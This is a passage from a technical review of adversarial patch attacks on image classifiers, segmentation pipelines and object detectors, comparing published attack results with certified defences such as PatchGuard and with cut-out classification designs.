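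A patch within a cell's receptive field does not necessarily control that cell, given the bell curve that Luo and colleagues found. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, tested how much distant parts of an image interact. They replaced small squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If the squares contribute independently, the separate changes in the logit should add up to the joint change. For VGG-16, the separate changes nearly added up to the joint change when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. The simple sum in the example therefore describes VGG-16 better than it describes the deeper networks. However, averaging the colour of squares is a mild test, and an optimised patch could produce interactions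 that averaging does not.

### Attention

In a vision transformer, a patch can reach distant areas through attention. The network turns each small square of the picture into a list of numbers, a token. At every attention layer it computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares the query q of token i with the key k of every token j, and a softmax turns the matches into weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

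Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer then uses these weights to mix the tokens' values into token i.

A picture 224 pixels square contains 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. If a query matches the keys of all 196 squares equally well, each key gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one key's match exceeds the rest by 5.3, it gets half the total weight, and a lead of 9.9 gives it 99%. An attacker can therefore raise the patch's weight as well as its scores when the model uses attention, whereas average pooling fixes each cell's weight at 1/49 and lets the attacker raise only the scores.

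Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why a single patch can draw attention from most queries at once. In trained networks, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If the patch's key moves towards the queries, it becomes the best match for nearly all of them. Trained weights also amplify small changes. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the largest amplification factor of the combined query and key weights was 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

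The attack adds a term to the usual objective to reward a close match between the patch's key and the queries. The version shown below targets the query of the class token, an extra token that gathers evidence for the final label. The patch covered 16 by 16 pixels, exactly one token, in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks were white-box, and any wrong label counted as a success. DeiT-B is a transformer the same size as ViT-B but with an improved training method, and "384" marks versions that take larger pictures.

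| Network | Patch's share of picture | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy under standard attack | Accuracy with attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The standard attack already defeats ViT-B almost completely, and the attention term adds little on the DeiT models. The term matters most on ViT-B-384, where the patch is one token among 576. The patch's corner position also makes the comparison with ResNet-50 less clear. Convolution, unlike attention, has a built-in decline in influence with distance, and few cells have their centres near a corner. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the middle could affect ResNet-50 more.

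### The saliency hypothesis

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. They base this on classifier training, which counts only one label as correct even when a photograph contains several items, so the network has to learn to pick out the most "salient" one.

If "salient" means that the patch produces larger scores than real objects do, the unusually large local logits support the hypothesis. But under that definition, the hypothesis means little more than that the patch outscores the objects, and it does not explain how a patch changes cells elsewhere. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested the hypothesis themselves, using much smaller patches than the toaster sticker.

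"LaVAN: Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise" tested patches of 42 by 42 pixels on pictures 299 pixels square, covering about 2% of the area and avoiding the main object. The attack used full access to the target network, Inception-v3. Each patch was optimised to increase the logit of the target class and reduce the logit of whichever class currently ranked highest. When a patch was optimised for a single photograph and position, shifting it by one pixel was enough to restore the original label. The paper then trained each patch on random positions in 100 photographs, much as Brown and colleagues had done.

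Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 target classes and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With patches restricted to valid pixel colours, the target became the top label in 74.1% of cases but reached a probability of at least 90% in only 28.3%. The original label lost the top spot in 78.9% of cases, so a third class occasionally won.

Success varied greatly with the target and the original picture. On a photograph of a banana, the average probability of the target class was 0.98 with the "baseball" patch and 0.91 with the "iPod" patch, but only 0.06 with the "volcano" patch. On a photograph of an academic gown, the baseball patch averaged 0.18 and none of the other 13 exceeded 0.02. Karmon and colleagues suggest that targets with a distinctive local structure are easier to imitate than those with a global one. This fits the pooling account, because a few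 cells can contain the stitching of a baseball, while the evidence for a volcano normally extends over much of the picture. The results fit less well with the claim that patches are more salient than any real object, since nearly all of them failed on the academic gown.

### What gradient maps can and cannot show

Karmon and colleagues wanted to find out which areas of the patched photographs the network associated with the wrong label. They changed the pixels of the whole picture step by step, following the gradient, until the classifier returned the original label, and added up the size of the changes at each pixel. They reasoned that if the patch were the most salient thing in the picture, the largest changes should be there.

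When steps moved a patched picture towards its original label, the areas with the largest changes seldom overlapped the patch. For patches with valid colours, the 42 by 42 window with the largest total change overlapped the patch in only 5.4% of cases, and the window with the largest change at any single pixel did so in 0.6%. Steps away from the target label gave 5.2% and 0.7%. A window chosen at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2% to 3% of the time. In one case, a patch made the network label a sports car "iPod" with 98% confidence, but the map of changes highlighted the car and barely marked the patch.

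Karmon and colleagues conclude from gradients that the patch is often not salient to the network. But a gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in an area, which can differ greatly from how much that area contributes to the output. In the example with 49 cells, adding 1 to the toaster's local logit in any cell raises its overall logit by 1/49, so the gradient is the same in every cell, although four cells supply the toaster's entire score. Optimisation may increase this difference, because an attacker keeps adjusting the patch until small changes no longer help much, and by then the gradient there is small.

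Grad-CAM, a common method for explaining a network's decisions, multiplies late features by their gradients, so it also reflects how strongly an area activates the network. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) reports that a Grad-CAM map for the wrong label normally highlights an adversarial patch very strongly. This differs from LaVAN's result, but the two are compatible because the methods measure different things. *SpaNN* (2025) also uses activations, detecting patches by applying a series of thresholds to the activations of a network's first layer.

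*Fooling Network Interpretation* also describes patches that can change the label while the Grad-CAM map highlights other regions. Their objective includes an extra term that suppresses the map at the patch's location. In a network that ends like ResNet-50, the map essentially shows the target class's positive local logits. A patch that changes the label to the target without appearing on the map must therefore raise those logits in other cells, which it can do only if their receptive fields include the patch.

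Gradient maps can suggest which pixel changes would be effective, and Grad-CAM can often locate a patch that wasn't designed to evade it, but neither can show that an area had no effect on the label. The dependable test is to compare the classifier's labels for the photograph with and without the patch. If nothing else differs, the patch caused the new label, whatever the map highlights.

### Classifiers with small receptive fields

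If wide receptive fields and unlimited local scores make the attack possible, a classifier without them should resist it. Brendel and Bethge had already built a network with narrow receptive fields, BagNet, to make decisions easier to explain. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 windows with single-cell ones, so that each late feature depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear layer turns each feature into local logits, and the network averages these and applies softmax. This design matches the example above, except that BagNet has many more cells.

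BagNet is surprisingly accurate for a model that ignores how the parts of a picture fit together. Using squares 33 pixels wide, it ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was about 80%. BagNet's errors show that a small area can override the rest of a scene even without an attacker. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber had apple-like edges. VGG-16 also misclassified that photograph.

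Narrow fields limit how many cells a patch can reach. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and cells s pixels apart, Xiang and colleagues give the largest possible number of affected cells along each side as

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The version of BagNet with 17-pixel squares has a grid of 26 by 26 cells, 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture, can affect at most 6 by 6 of them, or 5% of the grid. For ResNet-50 the same formula gives 17 cells along each side, and its grid has only seven.

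Brendel and Bethge's network averages local scores without limiting their size, so a patch that affects only 5% of the cells could still change the label by producing very large scores there. Clipped BagNet, an early defence that Xiang and colleagues describe, therefore passes every local logit u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. If a patch affects k cells, those cells can add at most 2k to the difference between two classes' total scores. When the correct class leads by more than 2k in the unaffected cells, no patch of that size can change the label.

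A cap protects the photograph only if ordinary evidence comes reasonably close to it. In the example with 49 cells, the banana's local logits of 10 lie on the low part of this curve, so raising them from 0 to 10 gains the banana only 0.30 per cell, or 6.0 over 20 cells. The patch can gain up to 1.76 per cell for the toaster, or 7.0 over 4 cells, so the toaster still wins.

PatchGuard removes suspicious evidence instead of merely limiting it. For each class, it does the following:

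1. Set all negative local logits to zero, since an attacker could use them to pull down the correct class.
2. Slide a window over the grid, as large as the area that a patch could affect, and find the position with the most evidence for the class.
3. Delete the evidence in that window.
4. Add up what remains.

PatchGuard chooses the class with the highest remaining total. If the patch in the example affects a block of 2 by 2 cells and gives the toaster 106 in each, PatchGuard deletes all four, and the toaster's total falls to zero. It also deletes four of the banana's cells, but the other 16 still total 160. If the patch had also covered four of those 16 cells, the banana's total would still be 120.

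The window always takes the position with the most evidence, so if the attacker uses lower scores to make it settle elsewhere, it still removes at least as much evidence as the patch added. Xiang and colleagues prove that no patch can leave a wrong class with more evidence than that class has outside the patch. They then check every patch position for each photograph. If the correct class wins in the worst case, the photograph counts towards certified accuracy, the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly with a proof that no patch within the size limit can change the label.

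The table gives results for BagNet with 17-pixel squares. PatchGuard's accuracy on clean pictures varies slightly with the patch size it allows for, and the figures here are for patches covering 1% of the image.

| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified (1% / 3% patch) | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified (1% / 3% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | none | 99.6% | none |
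| BagNet | 56.5% | none | 95.9% | none |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% / 3.1% | 94.9% | 74.6% / 45.9% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 55.1% | 32.3% / 19.7% | 95.2% | 89.0% / 83.0% |

With ten classes, narrow receptive fields and masking protect most photographs with a modest loss of accuracy. With 1,000 classes, accuracy falls by about 20 percentage points and the guarantee covers fewer than a third of photographs. Part of PatchGuard's lead over Clipped BagNet comes from training that took account of the defence, whereas Clipped BagNet was trained in the ordinary way. The certified figures are lower limits, so a real attack might succeed less often than they allow.

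These results support the explanation that small patches can override the scene because of large receptive fields and unlimited scores, since restricting both gives guarantees that neither ResNet-50 nor plain BagNet has. The restricted classifiers still return a single label, so competition between labels alone does not make every small patch effective. By 2025, the defence PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image and works with any classifier, had overtaken the designs with small receptive fields.

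### Classifiers that return several labels

A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each class is present, so a patch can add "toaster" without removing "banana". Suppose the classifier in the example reports every class with a logit above 2. The patch that gave "toaster" 99% under softmax now produces both labels. To remove "banana", the attacker must lower the banana logit, for instance with a local banana logit of about −26 in each of the four cells. This is possible as long as local logits have no lower limit, and wide receptive fields make it easier.

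Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, confirm that patches can make multi-label classifiers report classes that are absent and miss classes that are present. Their defence treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and applies PatchCleanser to each one. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes, average precision on clean pictures was 91.1% without the defence and 85.3% with it. The defence guaranteed an average precision of 44.9% against any single patch covering up to 2% of the picture. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, the guarantee was 56.0%.

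The gap between 85.3% and 44.9% covers every case in which the proof fails, so it does not measure how much damage patches do. Jacob and colleagues did not run actual attacks, and they point out that PatchCleanser's masks can hide small objects, which are common in MS-COCO.

In a multi-label classifier, a patch in the bottom left corner might affect "dog" and "bicycle", while "people" is vulnerable only near the top. A single patch cannot be in both places, so at least one label must stay correct. Accounting for this in the analysis raised the guarantee on MS-COCO from 41.8% to 44.9%. A single-label classifier lacks this protection because its only answer is lost as soon as any wrong class scores higher.

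Attacks that spread faint noise over the whole picture support the same conclusion. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) reports that adding labels gets harder as the number of labels to add increases, and that only a few of the attacks could make a model report every label. But such noise alters every object directly, which a patch does not. A better test would give one network two output layers, a softmax and a set of separate yes-or-no decisions, and count how often each still reports "banana" when the same patch is present.

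Removing competition may also introduce a new weakness, depending on how the classifier pools its evidence. *[CLS] is Not Enough* (2026) compares two ways of scoring classes in a transformer. Scores from the class token work better for large objects such as giraffes, while taking the highest score from any one square works better for small ones such as cups and computer mice. The comparison involves no attacks, but the highest-score rule would let a patch add "toaster" by raising the toaster score enough in a single square, regardless of the other 195.

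## Why should classifying each object separately contain the patch?

Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to do less damage to detectors and segmentation models than to whole-image classifiers. They predicted that such a model would label the patch "toaster" without changing its labels for the rest of the picture, but they did not test this. These models don't have to choose one label for the whole picture, but if they label each object using features of the whole picture, a patch can still change the features used for a distant object. Classifying each object from its own cut-out removes both problems, and for this design the prediction about the other objects follows from a short argument.

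### The independence argument

Let x be the photograph without the patch and x′ the same photograph with it. A segmenter divides the photograph into k regions and returns masks m₁ to mₖ, each a grid with 1 at every pixel of its region and 0 elsewhere. The pipeline multiplies the photograph by one mask at a time and passes the result to a classifier f:

labelᵢ = arg max f(mᵢ ⊙ x)

*Open-Vocabulary Universal Image Segmentation with MaskCLIP* (2022) uses this step in its baseline, with CLIP as the classifier.

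Suppose the banana's mask m is the same in both photographs, and the patch lies entirely outside it. Inside the mask, the two photographs have identical pixels. Outside it, the multiplication sets every pixel to zero. Therefore

m ⊙ x′ = m ⊙ x

and the classifier receives the same input both times, so it must return the same label with the same probability. The size and colours of the patch make no difference, nor does the attacker's knowledge of the network. The classifier itself can be as fragile as VGG16. PatchGuard's guarantee, by comparison, has a size limit, but it does not depend on a segmenter drawing the same outline twice.

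The equality is only approximate for a printed sticker, because the sticker may cast a shadow on the banana or change the camera's exposure, and image compression can blend colours across the sticker's edge. The attacker has little control over these effects, which resemble the ordinary differences between two photographs of the same table.

The table below applies the argument to the tabletop scene. Brown and colleagues measured the first row; the second is an illustration.

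| System | Without the sticker | With the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image classifier (VGG16) | banana | toaster |
| Cut-out pipeline (hypothetical) | banana, notebook | banana, notebook, toaster |

The argument guarantees only the labels "banana" and "notebook". The sticker itself would probably still be labelled "toaster", and reporting a toaster that is not there could mislead a robot sent to find one. The sticker might get another label alone on a blank background, because its designers optimised it inside full photographs. If the pipeline also labels the table, the sticker leaves a hole in the table's mask, so the classifier's input for the table changes.

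### Three conditions

An object's label is safe from the patch if:

1. the object's mask is the same with and without the patch;
2. the patch does not overlap the mask;
3. no pixels from outside the mask influence the classifier.

An attacker can try to violate the first two assumptions by corrupting the mask or placing the patch on the object. The assumption that masks stay unchanged is demanding because segmenters usually process the whole image, and *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) lists attacks that change segmentation labels far from the patch. The designer alone decides whether pixels outside the mask reach the classifier, and many pipelines include them.

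### How outside pixels reach the classifier

The simplest way to classify an object separately is to crop a rectangle around it and leave the background inside the rectangle visible. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, selected 1,000 pictures from MS-COCO and found that only about 58% of the pixels in an object's bounding box belonged to the object. The boxes covered about a third of the picture on average, so roughly 14% of the picture was inside the box but outside the object, which is enough room for a patch that never touches the object.

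Some pipelines enlarge the box further. *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026) takes its masks from Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines regions without naming them. It crops a box around each mask, with an adjustable margin whose stated purpose is to preserve some surrounding context, and then applies the mask to the crop. The pipeline meets the condition if this last step blanks everything outside the object, including the margin, but not if the surroundings stay visible.

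Filling the background with a fixed grey adds no information from the rest of the scene. The photograph's own average colour would be a less safe fill, because the patch would change it slightly. Blurring the background would destroy most of the patch's fine pattern but still let its broad colours through.

A shared feature map breaks the condition less visibly, because the pipeline still uses a mask. Let F(x) be the grid of features and Fⱼ(x) the features in cell j. Masked average pooling computes

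v = Σⱼ mⱼFⱼ(x) / Σⱼ mⱼ

whereas a cut-out pipeline computes F(m ⊙ x). As with Fast R-CNN's cropped feature map, the features inside the banana's outline may already depend on the patch. Current systems use both designs. In *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments* (2026), CLIP and SigLIP encode each masked region separately, while Grounded-SAM, SAM 3 and C-RADIOv3 pool features under the mask.

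Other methods direct the classifier's attention to a region without hiding the rest of the image. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023) supplies the mask as an extra channel alongside the full picture, which preserves the surroundings the model needs for questions about how an object relates to its environment. *LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a learned bias to its attention scores to steer attention towards the masked region. A finite bias lowers the weight of squares outside that region but does not set it to zero. The 12-layer version adds the bias only in the last three layers, so information can move freely between the patch and the object in the first nine.

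A pipeline can also classify a proper cut-out and then combine the result with a prediction based on the whole picture. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, do this in their system OVSeg. MaskFormer, a segmentation model, proposes the masks and gives each a class probability p from its own features. CLIP gives a second probability q from the cut-out. On ADE20K, a benchmark of densely labelled scenes, the final score for each class is

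p^0.3 · q^0.7

If CLIP gives "banana" 10 times the probability of "toaster", a patch can still reverse the label by making MaskFormer give "toaster" more than 10^(7/3), or about 215, times the probability of "banana". The cut-out therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Using CLIP's prediction alone would restore the condition but reduce accuracy. On the 150-class version of ADE20K, mIoU was 25.1% with CLIP alone and 29.6% with both predictions.

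### Picking one label for the scene

Even a strict cut-out pipeline becomes vulnerable again if it must return one label for the whole photograph. It still labels the banana's cut-out "banana", but it may choose the label of the sticker's cut-out for the photograph.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline, OCCAM, in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* It segments the picture, and for each mask it replaces everything outside the mask with grey, enlarges the object and classifies it with CLIP. It then selects one mask as the main object and returns that object's label.

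The OCCAM paper compared several rules for selecting a mask on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds that may not match the species. It measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. CLIP scored 83.6% on the original pictures and 96.7% on cut-outs made with the true masks. When OCCAM selected the mask with the most confident prediction, accuracy fell to 78.6%, so this rule often chooses badly even without an attacker. It would probably select a mask containing a patch optimised to give "toaster" a very high probability. A rule based on the average uncertainty of five CLIP models reached 86.8%, and a patch would have to produce confident predictions across the ensemble to exploit it.

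*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) describes RCOR, a system that classifies rectangular crops of an image. RCOR multiplies the classifier's confidence on each crop by an "objectness" score, which measures how much the crop looks like an object, and picks the crop with the highest product. It then compares that product with the classifier's confidence on the full image multiplied by the highest objectness score of any crop.

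Suppose, using invented numbers, that the banana's crop excludes the sticker and has w = 0.6 and p = 0.90, for a product of 0.54. The sticker's crop has w = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for a product of 0.495, so the banana's crop scores higher. But the whole-image classifier also returns "toaster" with 99% confidence. Its product is 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594, the highest of the three, so RCOR returns "toaster". A fallback to the full picture can therefore bring back the original attack after the crops have contained it. A pipeline avoids this problem by returning all the labels with their locations.

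### Accuracy on clean pictures

Removing an object's surroundings can raise or lower accuracy, depending mainly on whether the surroundings were helpful and whether the classifier has learned to handle cut-outs. The table compares whole pictures with cut-outs. The "best mask" column uses the true mask or, for the four tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, the mask that gives the correct label the highest probability. No real system could select masks that way, so these figures show what cut-outs could achieve with near-ideal selection. The last column uses the uncertainty rule.

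| Test | Classifier | Whole picture | Cut-out, best mask | Cut-out, automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten MS-COCO classes (Borji) | ResNet-18 | 66.9% | 80.3% | not tested |
| ImageNet-S (Dinh-Duc and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.5% | 63.5% | not tested |
| Waterbirds, worst group | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
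| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |

The last four tests favour cut-outs because they deliberately use misleading or unusual backgrounds. As in a scene with a patch, something outside the object pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, but nobody optimised these backgrounds against the network. On Waterbirds, with the same segmenter and the best mask, the softer method Alpha-CLIP reached 89.1%, while grey cut-outs reached 96.0%. Part of that gap may come from differences between the two models, since Alpha-CLIP was also less accurate without a useful mask.

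Borji trained a separate network for each type of input, so the classifier tested on cut-outs had also been trained on them. Bounding boxes gave 78.0% accuracy. Masks did better by about seven of the 300 test pictures, which could be chance, but the gain over full pictures is much larger. Many of these pictures contain several objects, and isolating one makes clear which object the classifier should name. For the same reason, when Borji ran ready-made networks on ObjectNet, a set of cluttered household photographs, accuracy on bananas rose from about 27% with full pictures to 70% with boxes.

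ImageNet-S is a better guide to ordinary photographs, and on it, using cut-outs lowered CLIP's accuracy by ten percentage points with ViT-L/14 and by almost nine, from 66.5% to 57.9%, with the smaller ViT-B/16. The cut-out figures come from the version of CLIP that Liang and colleagues had fine-tuned on masked regions, so the fine-tuning may account for some of the loss. The methods that kept the surroundings visible did better than plain CLIP. With ViT-L/14, Alpha-CLIP reached 77.4% and LAS-CLIP 77.6%. A designer who cares only about clean accuracy therefore has good reason to choose one of these methods, even though they give up the guarantee.

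Liang and colleagues offer evidence that some of the loss comes from the odd appearance of a cut-out rather than from missing context. They gave an ordinary CLIP model the true masks of ADE20K, and it reached an mIoU of only 20.1%. When they instead used MaskFormer's imperfect masks and gave each the correct label for the object it overlapped most, mIoU was 66.5%. The classifier was thus a much bigger problem than the masks. CLIP had learned from natural photographs, which rarely contain large blank areas like those in a cut-out. Fine-tuning it on 440,000 masked regions and replacing the blank squares with learned tokens raised its mIoU on MaskFormer's masks from 14.3% to 25.1%. Leaving the background in did not help, since ordinary CLIP scored 13.8% on unmasked rectangular crops even when they were correctly placed.

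Context still matters for some objects. Janouskova and colleagues found that SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-type model, fell from 82.1% on full ImageNet pictures to 77.2% on crops. On Hard ImageNet, a subset in which objects and backgrounds are strongly linked, it fell from 74.4% to 57.3%. ConvNeXt, a conventional classifier, lost only 0.1 points on ImageNet and 4.9 on Hard ImageNet. Some of these losses occurred because the detector cropped the wrong area, and better localisation improved the results. On a collection of fungi, whose habitat can help identify the species, a specialist model fell from 18.6% to 13.6%.

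These crops still contained some background, so they do not measure the full effect of a mask. In principle, though, masking may reduce accuracy on ImageNet only slightly. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) estimates that, with an ideal choice of zoom, only 3.25% of ImageNet pictures need background information for a correct label. That estimate uses the correct label to choose the best zoom for each picture, so it is a lower limit on the accuracy a working system would lose.

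### One pass per region

Like R-CNN, a cut-out pipeline has to run the classifier separately on every region. For the tabletop scene, that might mean only three or four passes, but Liang and colleagues usually had about 100 mask proposals per picture. On an NVIDIA A5000 graphics processor, finding the masks took roughly 0.2 seconds and classifying them took 0.6 seconds.

In Dinh-Duc and colleagues' speed tests on an older T4 processor, CLIP ViT-L/14 took 14 milliseconds to process a single picture and handled about 82 pictures a second in large batches. At that rate, 100 cut-outs would take 1.2 seconds, about 85 times as long as one whole picture, not counting the segmenter's time.

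Designers can save time by discarding unpromising regions. OCCAM drops masks that cover less than 0.1% of the picture, have more than 30 separate pieces, or touch most of the picture's corners and sides. Each rule applies to one mask at a time, so a patch elsewhere cannot make the pipeline discard an unchanged banana mask. The waste-sorting pipeline also removes masks that overlap heavily with others, so a patch that creates a large new mask over the banana could cause the pipeline to drop the original one.

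*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) rejects foreground-only classification because it requires this extra computation and reliable masks in both training and use. The paper instead trains an ordinary classifier on objects pasted onto different backgrounds. The network learns to rely less on the usual surroundings, but it still receives the background pixels, so the independence argument does not apply.

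### No tests with patches

None of the cut-out results above comes from pictures with adversarial patches, and no published study appears to have tested such a pipeline against them. Recent work that joins SAM to CLIP does not appear to have done so either, including *CLIP-Guided Label-Free Discriminative Region Scoring for Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), which uses SAM masks and random crops to find informative parts of an object. *PAD* (2024) uses SAM masks to locate and remove patches, but not to label the objects.

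Borji's experiments with faint perturbations come closest to testing this. Networks trained on segmented objects resisted these attacks better than networks trained on boxes or full pictures, and removing the perturbation from the background helped further. But the attacker could still change the object's own pixels, whereas a patch beside the object leaves them unchanged.

A direct test would place patches beside objects and record whether each object's mask changed and whether its label changed. If a strict pipeline produces exactly the same mask and the patch lies outside it, the label cannot change, so a changed label would mean the implementation has an error. The open questions are how often a patch alters the masks and how often the altered masks lead to wrong labels.

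## Do object detectors confine the patch in practice?

Object detectors label each object separately, but most compute the labels from features of the whole picture, so they only partly meet the conditions for containing a patch. In tests since 2018, patches made for classifiers have had little effect on detectors, but patches made for the detector itself can make it miss objects elsewhere in the picture. This effect fades with distance on convolutional detectors. Some of the most dramatic early results also used colours that cannot exist.

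### Patches made for classifiers

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, pasted the toaster patch into a photograph of several objects, and Faster R-CNN still found and correctly named all of them, as Brown and colleagues had predicted. But the picture is an illustration, not a measured rate. It may also leave untested the other half of the prediction, that the detector would label the patch itself "toaster". The detectors in the rest of the paper were trained on the classes of the PASCAL VOC benchmark, which do not include toasters, so if this one was too, it could not have given the patch that label.

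Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the roughly 20,000 regions that Faster R-CNN considers, because a patch would have to change the outcome for a great many of them. A simpler explanation is that nobody had optimised the patch for this network. Pintor and colleagues' patches also seldom produced the intended label on classifiers they had not been optimised for, even though those classifiers return only one label.

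*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) measured how patches carried over from image classification affect object detectors. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 36.9 to 33.6, and four versions of YOLO, from YOLOv8 to YOLOv11, lost 3.0 to 4.4 points. Each detector lost 8% or 9% of its original score. The damage to objects away from the patch was probably smaller, because mAP also falls when a patch covers part of an object or when the detector reports the patch itself as an object. Adding noise to the patched images lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 20.9, but noise alone also reduces accuracy, so this larger drop does not measure the patch's effect.

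Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, placed an adversarial sticker at random in 128 photographs. They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and DETR, a transformer-based detector. In one example, DETR reported the sticker as a person with 96% confidence. They say that a sticker that touched no object did not affect the other detections, while one that overlapped an object could also lower accuracy on others. They do not explain how they optimised the sticker, and they list no scores for the same photographs without it, so the size of any drop in accuracy is unknown.

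### DPatch

To attack the detector itself, Liu and colleagues reused the loss that trains it. A detector learns from pictures in which people have marked every object with a box and a class. The DPatch method pastes a patch into such a picture and replaces all the marks with a single one, the patch's own box, labelled with a class of the attacker's choice. The objective for a targeted patch is

P̂ = arg min_P E_{x,s} [ L( A(x, s, P); y_t, B_t ) ]

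Here A pastes the patch P into photograph x at a random shift s, y_t is the chosen class, and B_t is the patch's box. L is the usual detection loss, which combines errors in the class and in the position of the box. The new labels mark everything outside the patch as background, so the loss should be lowest when the detector treats the patch as the only valid region.

Liu and colleagues reported that a 20-by-20-pixel "tv" patch in the top left corner reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to about 1. After the same amount of training, a "cow" patch reduced it to 0.4, but a "bike" patch reduced it only to 24.7 and a "boat" patch to 33.5. A patch with no target class reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to roughly zero. They also counted the detectors' candidate regions by location and found that these spread over the whole image in clean pictures but clustered around the patch in patched ones.

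Two results are odd for an attack that has to influence distant objects. Widening the "cow" patch from 20 to 80 pixels, which made its area 16 times larger, lowered mAP only from 0.38 to 0.29. The position of the "bike" patch also made little difference, with mAP at 25.1 when the patch was in a fixed corner and 25.5 when it was placed at random.

### Patches with valid colours

A flaw in the method probably accounts for both. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that DPatch never limits its pixel values to the range that an image can contain. If black is 0 and white is 1, the optimisation can produce a value of 30, which can't be stored in an image file or printed. With unlimited values, even a tiny patch can produce very strong features and greatly disturb the detection of a distant object, on which its pixels would normally have little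 influence.

Lee and Kolter also changed the objective. They kept the true boxes and classes, y, and searched for the patch that makes the detector's loss on them as large as possible:

p ← clip( p + α · sign(∇ₚ J(h(A(p, x, t)), y)) )

Here h is the detector, J its loss, t a random transformation of the patch and α the step size. The update resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method, but it changes only the patch, and the attacker repeats it over many pictures and placements. The clip function keeps every value between 0 and 1.

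They compared the two methods on YOLOv3 with photographs from MS-COCO. The patches with unlimited pixel values measured 120 by 120 pixels and sat in the top left corner of a 416 by 416 pixel picture. Those with valid colours were 80 to 120 pixels wide, or about 4% to 8% of the picture's area, and appeared at random positions with small rotations and changes in brightness. The table gives mAP.

| Patch | Unlimited values, fixed corner | Valid colours, random position |
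|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.3 | 13.8 |

DPatch was only marginally more effective than a random image of the same size when its colours were limited to valid pixel values. Lee and Kolter's patch kept most of its effect. Those scores include even very low-confidence detections. At the stricter confidence threshold that YOLOv3 uses by default for live video, Lee and Kolter's patch cut mAP from 40.9 to 7.2.

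They suspect that DPatch struggles because its loss has only one target box. As long as the detector recognises the patch, the loss stays low even if the detector also reports the other objects. The detector often reported the patch with high confidence and still reported everything else, as Brown and colleagues expected. Their prediction therefore holds fairly well for an attacker who wants the patch recognised, but fails for one who wants to hide the other objects.

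Patches at random positions cover some objects, so part of the fall to 13.8 has nothing to do with remote influence. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, corrected for this by comparing each patched picture with the same picture carrying a plain white square in the same place. For each picture they computed

max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

where N_adv and N_white are the numbers of objects that YOLOv3 reported with the adversarial patch and with the white square. The average over all pictures is the attack success rate. If YOLOv3 finds ten objects beside the white square and three beside the patch, that picture scores 70%.

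Patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the picture, averaged 73.5% at random positions. Covering objects cannot alone explain that figure, although partly covered objects can still contribute to it. The result also depended on training the patch for many positions. A patch optimised only for the centre of the picture scored 95% there, but about 18% after a shift of as little as one pixel.

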